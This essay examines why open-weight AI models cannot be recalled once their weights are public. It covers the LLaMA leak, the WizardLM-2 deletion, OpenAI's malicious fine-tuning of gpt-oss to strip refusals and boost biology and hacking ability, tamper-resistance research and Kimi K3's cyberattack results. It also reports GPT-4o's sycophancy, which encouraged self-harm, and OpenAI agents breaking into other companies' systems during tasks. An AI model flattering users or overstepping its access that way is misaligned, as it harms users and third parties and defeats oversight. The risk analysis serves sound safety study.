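Meta offered LLaMA on 24 February 2023 to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Applicants had to accept a noncommercial licence, and Meta said it would approve them case by case, according to CyberScoop. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of the leak, says LLaMA outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison, so people outside the approved group had good reason to want it.

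On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan that let anyone download the whole LLaMA model through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Somebody then used Meta's GitHub page to ask the company to add the link there.

Meta could do little about this with its copyright licence. A licence sets the terms on which other people may use a work, and to enforce it the owner has to find and sue whoever broke those terms. Meta knew which researchers it had approved, but whoever posted the link was anonymous, and the people who downloaded the file had never agreed to Meta's terms. Copyright law might still have forbidden them to copy it, but Meta would have had to identify them one at a time, in many countries, and a court order against one would not have affected the rest.

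Even a holder the developer can identify may ignore a licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's later models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. A licence probably works best on large companies, which have assets to lose and lawyers to check the terms.

### Meta's takedown notices

Meta had more success with websites. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, a site can avoid liability for copyrighted material its users upload if it removes the material when the owner complains. This gives sites a strong reason to cooperate. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* describe roughly the following procedure:

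1. The owner sends a notice that identifies the material and claims copyright in it.
2. GitHub disables the material. If the complaint covers only part of a project, the user first gets a chance to change that part.
3. The user may send a counter-notice that disputes the claim.
4. GitHub waits 10 to 14 days, then restores the material unless the owner has started legal action.

On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice through OpSec Online, naming a single project, llama-dl. Other GitHub users had made hundreds of copies of that project, and Meta claimed that most or all of them also infringed its copyright. GitHub therefore applied the notice to all 403 projects at once. A lawsuit would have taken longer to achieve as much, but the notice bound only GitHub and had no effect on BitTorrent or on files that people had already saved.

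Even on GitHub, the removal was brief. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the user behind the project filed a counter-notice saying that copyright did not protect the material, and GitHub restored it. Meta does not appear to have taken the dispute further.

A draft counter-notice dated 31 March, posted on GitHub, suggests what the legal argument was, though the user may have filed something different. A chatbot apparently wrote the draft, since it opens with drafting instructions. One argument in it is that LLaMA was trained on public data, which is weak because a newspaper article that anyone can read online can still be under copyright. A better argument is that the weights come from a mathematical procedure and are not creative expression. If a court agreed, neither Meta's licence nor its takedown notices could rest on copyright. A court could have decided this if Meta had sued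 the user.

### What people built with LLaMA, and the senators' letter

Researchers at Stanford University built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA, but soon took it offline because it gave wrong and troubling answers and its costs were rising. Other people used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. In April 2023, Microsoft and Peking University built the first WizardLM on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, according to OSAI Index's *WizardLM*. Universities and companies could apply to Meta for the weights, so not all of these projects depended on the leak. But the leak also gave the weights to people whom Meta had never approved, and Meta could not see what they did with them.

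On 6 June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread, given how few protections came with it. They also wrote that when asked for a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it.

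The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what Meta had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model over a network instead. They requested answers and any takedown notices by 15 June. By then the model had been on the internet for three months, so even complete answers could only have helped with the next release.

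VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to open science. After restricted access failed, Meta largely gave it up and let anyone download its Llama models, under licences that permit much broader use. This may have been reasonable for models of that period, but Meta also gave up any chance of refusing to let them run.

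### The deletion of WizardLM-2

A Microsoft research group in Beijing published WizardLM-2, probably on Monday 15 April 2024. A copy of the original model description on Hugging Face gives that date, and OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, also wrote that Microsoft had announced the model on Monday. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) says the team published it on a Tuesday, which would be 16 April.

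Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any AI model before publication. It checked whether the model would carry out harmful tasks, such as writing violent or disturbing content. The WizardLM team apologised on 16 April, in a post that Android Authority reproduced, and said it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing. The team had not released a model for months and did not know the new process well. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again, according to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*.

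By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Hugging Face's upload history dates one copy to 16 April, a day after the release. Microsoft had a formal power to refuse, because a board had to approve every model, but it lost that power through an oversight that lasted a few hours.

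Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was especially dangerous, so this was an easy test of withdrawal in one respect. Microsoft noticed the problem almost immediately and acted on it. Withdrawal would be much harder for a developer that discovers a dangerous ability months after release, when many more people hold the model.

Microsoft also had less legal power over the copies than Meta did. The WizardLM team had published the model under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that gives anyone irrevocable permission to copy, change, sell and redistribute the work. People who re-uploaded the model could say that Microsoft had given them permission. Microsoft might have argued that the team had no authority to publish without the board's approval, but that would have been an awkward case to bring against strangers who had relied on an official release.

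A copy of the largest version of WizardLM-2 was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, so Microsoft either never asked the site to remove it or asked without success.

### How many people lose access

Removing the official copy still keeps many casual users away. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that ending service can make a model much less accessible.

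No public figures appear to compare downloads of LLaMA or WizardLM-2 before and after the removals. Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, the page for the surviving copy, showed 9,808 monthly downloads in July 2026, more than two years after Microsoft deleted the original. gpt-oss-120b, a newer model that OpenAI never withdrew, had over 3 million, about 300 times as many. The models' ages and abilities probably explain most of that difference. Download counts also include automated and repeated downloads, so they don't measure the number of holders. A proper test would track total downloads of a removed model, including every copy under another name, against those of a similar model that stayed up.

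Suppose 10,000 people would have downloaded a model, and a quick removal reduces this to 100. If each has a 1% chance of using it to cause harm, the expected number who do so falls from 100 to 1. This is a very large benefit for scams or harassment, where the damage depends on how many people take part. But the earlier formula still gives about a 63% chance that at least one of the remaining 100 causes harm. If one misuse could cause a catastrophe, the removal leaves most of the risk in place. The real result would probably be worse, because people who want to misuse a model are likely to search harder for it than everyone else.

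Companies that run models for others are another place to cut access. Featherless' *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) lists the largest WizardLM-2 at 8-bit precision. At that precision, its 141 billion parameters take up about 141 gigabytes, several times the memory of a typical home graphics card. Many people who want to use the model therefore need a host. Hosts have names, addresses and customers, so a court or government can reach them much more easily than it can reach an anonymous person with a copy of the model.

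Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM-2 did not stop other companies from offering it. OctoAI had begun offering the model before Microsoft took it down and kept it available afterwards, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned." OctoAI also tested the model for toxicity and published the results, but it could not decide whether anyone else should run it. Featherless still listed the model in May 2026. Commercial hosts can be an effective barrier only if something obliges them to stop offering a withdrawn model.

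OctoAI gave its version a name that a search for "WizardLM" would not find, and a takedown notice has to identify the material it covers. Toh and Jain point out that anyone with a copy of a model can also compress it, combine it with others or build it into an agent without the developer knowing. The developer would have to find these versions before it could remove everything derived from its model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with many others, and fine-tuning can also strip out built-in labels that would help to trace the model.

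Withdrawing a model also creates safety risks. People who still want it have to get it from a stranger, who may have altered it. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes through many hands, it is easier for someone to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The developer also loses the obvious place to publish a corrected version. Leaving the page up with a warning and a safer replacement might therefore protect ordinary users better than deleting it, although the original would be easier to find.

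### Download sites in 2026

The law and technology of recalling a model have improved little since these cases. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues still saw no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of published weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same finding from the report's previous edition. Casper and colleagues contrast published weights with OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone.

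Downloads, however, depend heavily on one company, Hugging Face, which Özcan and colleagues describe as the central place to publish open models. They counted more than 200,000 text-generation models there in July 2025. Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so new systems spread through the site quickly. Bengio and colleagues suggest such sites could use their terms of service to remove models that people have modified for harmful purposes.

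A hosting site has the most influence over a model's spread before anyone downloads it. If Hugging Face had held WizardLM-2 for a day before making it public, Microsoft could probably have cancelled the release without anyone obtaining a copy. Such a delay would be a minor inconvenience to developers of safe models. It would not prevent a leak like LLaMA's, which spread through BitTorrent, and a developer in a hurry could publish somewhere else.

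Hugging Face would also have to want this role. In 2024 the company and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, were disappointed that Microsoft had removed WizardLM-2 and tried to reach an arrangement with Microsoft that would meet users' needs. Because Hugging Face exists to distribute models, it has an interest in keeping popular ones available.

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that run AI models, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models. Nvidia earns more when more people run models on their own hardware, so it may be reluctant to remove models from the site. But the purchase would also put the site under an American company that needs government permission to export its most advanced chips. If officials wanted a model taken down, they would have considerable influence over Nvidia even without a law requiring it, but that influence would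 not extend to copies people had already saved.

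## OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss

Microsoft published WizardLM-2 without finishing its safety tests and then couldn't recall it. OpenAI tested two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, before publishing their weights in August 2025, and it treated the decision to publish as final. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Its only chance to refuse was therefore before publication, when it had to judge how dangerous the models might become after other people changed them.

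### Training gpt-oss to be harmful

Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that such figures describe only the version the developer releases, and somebody who wants to misuse a model will change it. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore took the attacker's side and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as harmful as they could. They call this malicious fine-tuning. It had four stages:

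1. They trained a version of the model that almost never refused a request but kept its general abilities.
2. They gave one version further training in biology and another further training in hacking, with access to tools such as a web browser.
3. They compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.
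4. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged whether the altered model reached "High" capability under the company's safety rules.

A model reaches High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a version of gpt-oss that did worse than o3 would presumably be below High too. In July 2025 the company had released ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that it treated as High in biology, and relied on safeguards around the model to prevent misuse. It couldn't rely on such safeguards for gpt-oss, so the model itself had to be incapable of serious harm.

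Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical experts, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This assumption is sensible because a group that could build such a model would gain little from downloading OpenAI's. OpenAI did not try malicious fine-tuning for AI self-improvement, the third danger its rules cover, because it thought gpt-oss was too far below High for a little extra training to matter.

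### Results in biology and hacking

The biology tests mostly used harmless questions that require the same skills as dangerous work. OpenAI compared the models' scores with those of scientists who had doctorates and laboratory experience.

| Biology test | Experts' score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
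| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts |

The altered model was therefore good at answering questions about biology but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, which covers the final release version, o3 also led on practical knowledge. Some of the tests have margins of error of several points, so this difference probably means very little.

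SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In OpenAI's own tests it was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, usually by a small margin, but it clearly beat all three competitors at finding errors in unpublished procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

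This comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave its own model special training but left the competing models as they were. A determined attacker could improve those models too.

Malicious fine-tuning improved the model's hacking much less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 exercises from hacking competitions, in which players break into deliberately flawed software, then tested it on harder exercises meant for professionals. The altered model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its score was three points below o3's. OpenAI also set up five simulated computer networks, and no model completed an attack on any of them without help.

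Wallace and colleagues found that the model usually failed for reasons unrelated to hacking. It managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker working in private might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

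### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

The review improved the biology tests. OpenAI added training material on faulty laboratory procedures because the model was weakest there. It built the test on unpublished procedures so the model could not have memorised them from the internet. It rejected a recommendation to run every test with more capable agent software around the model, saying it had partly tried this and expected little further gain. The reviewers could advise, but OpenAI's own advisory group judged the risk and the company decided whether to publish.

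On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published both models under the same permissive licence as WizardLM-2. The larger can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller on a machine with 16.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI argued for the release partly on the grounds that gpt-oss added little danger beyond that of models people could already download. Researchers call this added danger the marginal risk of a release. Measuring it is reasonable, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can easily download an equally dangerous one.

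However, a series of releases can each add little and still add up to a large increase. Suppose the best open-weight model has a score of *B* on some test of dangerous ability, and developers accept any release that raises the score by no more than *m*. After *n* releases the score could be as high as

*B* + *nm*

For example, the best model might score 40 on a test where a score of 60 would be dangerous. If developers regard 4 points as a small increase, five releases are enough to reach 60 without any of the five developers breaking the rule. Each can truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than what people already had.

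During OpenAI's tests, SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, the best open-weight model available at the time, and gpt-oss did better after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI then found that two newly released models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, roughly matched it. These releases by other companies made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss, although it was no less dangerous than before. Once OpenAI published it, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for whoever released a model next.

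Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or critical danger without any single large step, and they recommend also considering absolute risk. OpenAI did this by also requiring gpt-oss to be below High. A fixed limit can stop the gradual increase only if developers keep to it after a competitor has passed it. By then a developer that refuses to publish loses users and prevents little harm, so it will be tempted to raise the limit.

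It may also become harder to tell whether a model is below such a limit. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected that ruling out the next level of danger with existing tests might soon be difficult or impossible. OpenAI got a fairly clear answer for gpt-oss partly because the model was well behind the best closed models.

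Choosing the baseline is also difficult, as Zhang notes. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which it hosts itself. OpenAI keeps control of o3 but gives up control of gpt-oss by publishing it. A measure of marginal risk based only on abilities omits this difference, so publishing gpt-oss could appear to add no risk if the two models are about equally capable.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The largest downloadable models need more than a dozen 80-gigabyte chips, whereas gpt-oss-120b needs one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that two models with the same scores may differ in how easily people can run or retrain them. A smaller model with the same abilities as a larger one could give many more people access to those abilities, even though it doesn't advance the state of the art.

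### Arguments for publishing

People who favour open weights can reply that marginal risk must be weighed against marginal benefit. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.ai, lists many benefits. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model. Safety researchers can study the model's internal workings, which they can't do through a chat window. A security team can run the model itself during an attack instead of depending on a supplier.

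Some of these benefits were substantial for gpt-oss. The larger model came close to o3 on HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations. OpenAI suggested that the model might be especially useful in poorer countries, where cost and privacy often limit what clinics can use. If OpenAI had withheld it, patients and researchers would have lost these benefits, while anyone planning to misuse AI could have downloaded Kimi K2 instead.

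This argument is good for a model below the danger level that has close equivalents. It's much less convincing for the first model to offer a dangerous ability, because the developer's refusal could still keep that ability from the public. The argument about defence is also uncertain. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers for a while.

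The framework accepts part of this criticism. Because developers of open-weight models can't rely on controls after release, it recommends that they respond to warning signs at lower levels of ability than developers of hosted models do. The recommendation is more persuasive coming from Z.ai, which would have to delay or restrict some of its own models to follow it.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

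A developer would have less need to refuse if the copies could not do serious harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that people who hold a model's weights can undo ordinary safeguards with enough data and further training. Researchers have therefore tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch to test this. They first searched the training documents for words connected with biological threats, and about 92% contained too few to need further attention. In one version of the method, a small AI classifier checked some of the remaining documents and restored the harmless ones. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every document the search had flagged. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

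The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text. The filtering still worked as a safeguard, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This is a large improvement, but the longest attacks took only about 17 hours on two chips, and the researchers acknowledge that a serious attacker could train for longer. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless material they used as a substitute, together with its test questions, had cost its creators more than $200,000.

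The experiment was also limited to models with 6.9 billion parameters, about one-seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. These models were weaker than other open models of their size. Filtering didn't prevent a model from using dangerous information included in its prompt. Circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts how a model processes certain subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and dangerous information in the prompt.

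OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It reused filters from an older model and cut the text from several biology sources by about half. When the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, they found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology. The simplest explanation is that half the material is still plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness.

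More recent results are less encouraging. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of attacks on open-weight models, finds that current defences added after the main training largely fail. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that filtering, too, may add little or no resistance to further training. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had considered filtering more promising than other approaches but still called the protection of open-weight models immature.

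Even if filtering works for biology, it may be much harder to use against hacking. Most people who want an AI model for office work or programming would never notice if it lacked information about dangerous viruses. But programmers need a model that can recognise security flaws, and attackers can use the same skill. Removing this knowledge would make the model worse at its most profitable work.

### Abilities that later tools bring out

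OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the tools it had in August 2025. The weights of a published model stay the same, but people keep building better software around them. Someone might write a program that divides a long task among several copies of the model, tracks their progress and keeps them from stopping too soon. Such a program might help considerably with hacking, where many of the model's failures came from poor time management and trouble with tools.

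Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple software and that other researchers had got better results with more elaborate designs. OpenAI also had the model propose several next steps and choose the best one, but this and its other experiments raised the hacking scores by at most four points. These results give some reassurance about the methods of 2025, but people will still have the same weights in 2027, and the results are little guide to the methods available then.

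Zhang recommends that developers specify the time, skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment and money they expect an attacker to have. OpenAI described its imagined attacker's skills and budget, but not how long the attacker would keep trying. A developer could repeat the tests whenever better tools appear, but if it found that a published model had become more dangerous, it could only warn people.

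### Faults that appear only in use

Malicious fine-tuning shows what a bad actor might get a model to do, but it isn't designed to find bad behaviour that nobody asked for. A few months earlier, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, had caused that kind of behaviour. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

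OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic update passed the company's checks. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. The results of the standard tests looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

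| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 | Released the update to users |
| 26–27 | Watched how people used it and realised that something was wrong |
| Late on 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI found the fault and removed it for everyone within five days of starting the release. If gpt-oss had contained the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but everyone with a copy would have decided whether to install it. OpenAI might also have taken longer to notice the fault, because it can't see how people use their own copies. Publishing a model's weights therefore makes it harder for the developer to discover problems as well as to fix them.

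Sycophancy is a relatively mild example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during long tasks. A model that behaved this way might still pass a test of its knowledge of biology or hacking.

Holders can also introduce such faults by accident. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai reports that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers trained them to write insecure code.

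Even so, the framework leaves out the danger of people losing control of an AI system, because its authors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this worse. An open-weight model may be no more likely to misbehave than a closed one, but the harm also depends on whether somebody can stop the model afterwards, and publishing the weights clearly makes that harder.

Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases for open-weight models. OpenAI could offer a future open-weight model through ChatGPT for a few months before releasing its weights. This trial would probably catch a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's, which people noticed within a few days. It would be less likely to reveal behaviour that depends on tools nobody has built yet, or on later training by people who have copies of the model.

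## Kimi K3 and the hardware a downloaded model needs

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip, so restricting hardware would do little to stop people from using it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has more than 20 times as many parameters and needs at least a whole server of the newest chips. That makes it a better test of whether anyone can limit a model after its weights are public. Alexander's more relaxed view of open weights in 2026 depends partly on whether this is possible, because he assumes that people who download a model lack the hardware to build its successor.

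### The release of K3

Moonshot began offering K3 over the internet on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, it could still have cancelled the release. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted model and published their results on 23 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July.

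Other companies began hosting the model the day its weights came out. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers that day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received.

Under Moonshot's own licence for K3, a company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially if its group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months. This gives Moonshot some say over the largest hosts, which are also the companies best able to run K3 at scale. But the clause doesn't cover smaller hosts or companies that run K3 only for their own work, and Moonshot would have as much trouble enforcing it against anonymous holders as Meta had with LLaMA.

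### What K3 can do

On Moonshot's own tests, K3 is close to the best closed models at programming and office work and further behind in science. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. Small differences mean little because the models often ran with different agent software and Fable's safeguards passed some tasks to another model.

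Outside rankings were similar. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both American models in the evaluator Arena's tests of website programming. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that K3 came fourth in the world on an index that combines many tests.

K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than the best American models. In the simulated company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 was unable to do this with any of them.

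But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it a way in.

A model that rarely succeeds becomes more dangerous when someone can run it many times. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts have about a 90% chance of at least one success. The testers capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, so each would cost at most $1,500 at Moonshot's prices. One success in ten is a very rough estimate, and a real company might notice the early failures. Still, this is a good reason to care how widely people can scale K3, even if nobody can stop them from running it.

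### Hardware for one copy

Chips have to hold a model's weights in memory to run it. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A trillion parameters at half a byte each take 500 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. In practice, Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, needs about 640 gigabytes including working memory, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*.

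K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them in half a byte each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

The actual file is 1,561 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists several parts that Moonshot kept at higher precision, and the scaling factors for the compressed weights also take up some space. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Most of the model consists of 896 specialised parts called experts, and each layer uses 16 of them at a time. This saves a lot of arithmetic but little memory, since the next token may need different experts.

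SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of a program for running models, says one copy of the model needs 8 of Nvidia's B300 chips, 16 of the slightly older B200 or H200, or 32 of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. According to the cloud company Spheron, eight B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, about 25 gigabytes too little to load the model file.

SGLang had fully checked only the B300 version with the final weights, but another cloud company, Hyperstack, ran K3 on 32 H100s the day after its release. The service was working eleven minutes after Hyperstack started the software. Those chips cost $64 an hour to rent, or $2 per chip. Runpod charges about $72 an hour for a server with eight B300s.

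Someone could therefore run a private copy of K3 for a day for less than $2,000. To prevent this, a government would have to deny everyone who might misuse the model access to 32 fairly old chips. It might manage this for a few named people, but hardly for the general public.

### A thousand copies and a training run

A thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model would need 8,000 of the 80-gigabyte chips. K3 is larger, so a thousand copies need 32,000 H100s, or 8,000 B300s.

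Moonshot hasn't said how much computing it used to train K3, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024 allows an estimate for a large training run. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on export controls, reports that Meta used more than 16,000 H100s for a total of 30.84 million chip-hours, to perform 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators often set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. At Meta's efficiency, that would take

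30.84 million × (10 ÷ 3.8) ≈ 81 million chip-hours

or about 38,000 H100s for 90 days. The table compares this with running K3 for the same period, at Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour.

| | One copy of K3 | A thousand copies | Training with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 32 | 32,000 | 38,000 |
| Rent for 90 days | $138,000 | $138 million | $162 million |
| Where the chips can be | One small data centre | Many unconnected data centres | One site, or a few with very fast links |

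The training figure leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and the leading models of 2026 probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. Even so, running a thousand copies of K3 takes nearly as many chips as a large training run, so the number of chips alone doesn't make training much easier to prevent than running those copies.

The arrangement of the chips matters more. During training they constantly exchange results, so a developer has to connect tens of thousands of them and keep them working together for months. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so their owner can spread them over hundreds of data centres in different countries. A partly successful attempt to restrict chips also hinders training more than it hinders running copies. Someone who gets half the chips needed for a thousand copies can still run 500, but a developer with half the chips for a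 training run waits twice as long, and its model may be out of date when it is finished.

A thousand copies can also serve far more than a thousand agents, because one server handles many requests at once. In SGLang's tests, a server with eight B300s accepted between 60 and 101 requests at a time, depending on the settings. At 64 requests per server, a thousand agents would need only 16 servers, or 128 chips, and cost about $1,150 an hour. Those tests used fairly short requests of about 9,000 tokens. Agents on long tasks need more memory, so fewer would fit on each server.

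So a government could hardly stop anyone from running a single copy of K3, or even a few dozen agents. It might stop someone from running a thousand full servers, and it has the best chance of stopping them from training a successor, though that chance depends on what the rules cover. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, think-tank researcher Ryan Fedasiuk, citing the White House, says Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia's GB300 servers in Thailand. American rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but appeared to let them rent the same chips abroad.

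### Smaller models and cheaper training

These limits weaken as developers get the same results from less hardware. Lower precision has already made K3 much smaller. At the commonly used two bytes per parameter, it would take up 5,600 gigabytes, more than three times its actual size.

Smaller models can also catch up with larger ones. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters that essentially matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, on a test of Korean office work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model that came first or second among open-weight models on most tests of programming and agent work.

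| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte chips for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 at two bytes per parameter | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 70 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro at half a byte | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| K2-Horizon at half a byte | 375 billion | 188 GB | 3 |
| Solar Open 2 at half a byte | 250 billion | 125 GB | 2 |

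Neither result shows that a small model can replace K3. Solar's developers built it for Korean office work, which is what that test measured. K2-Horizon's comparison seems to have left out K3, because it puts GLM-5.2 far ahead of all other open-weight models on a physics test where K3 leads in Moonshot's figures. K2-Horizon's developers also say their model remains well behind in expert-level science.

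The best open-weight models have been getting bigger. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as its predecessors and needs twice as many H200 chips. A government that tried to contain K3 by limiting hardware might therefore succeed for a year or two, until a much smaller model could do the same things. The government would then have to apply the limit to far more people or abandon it.

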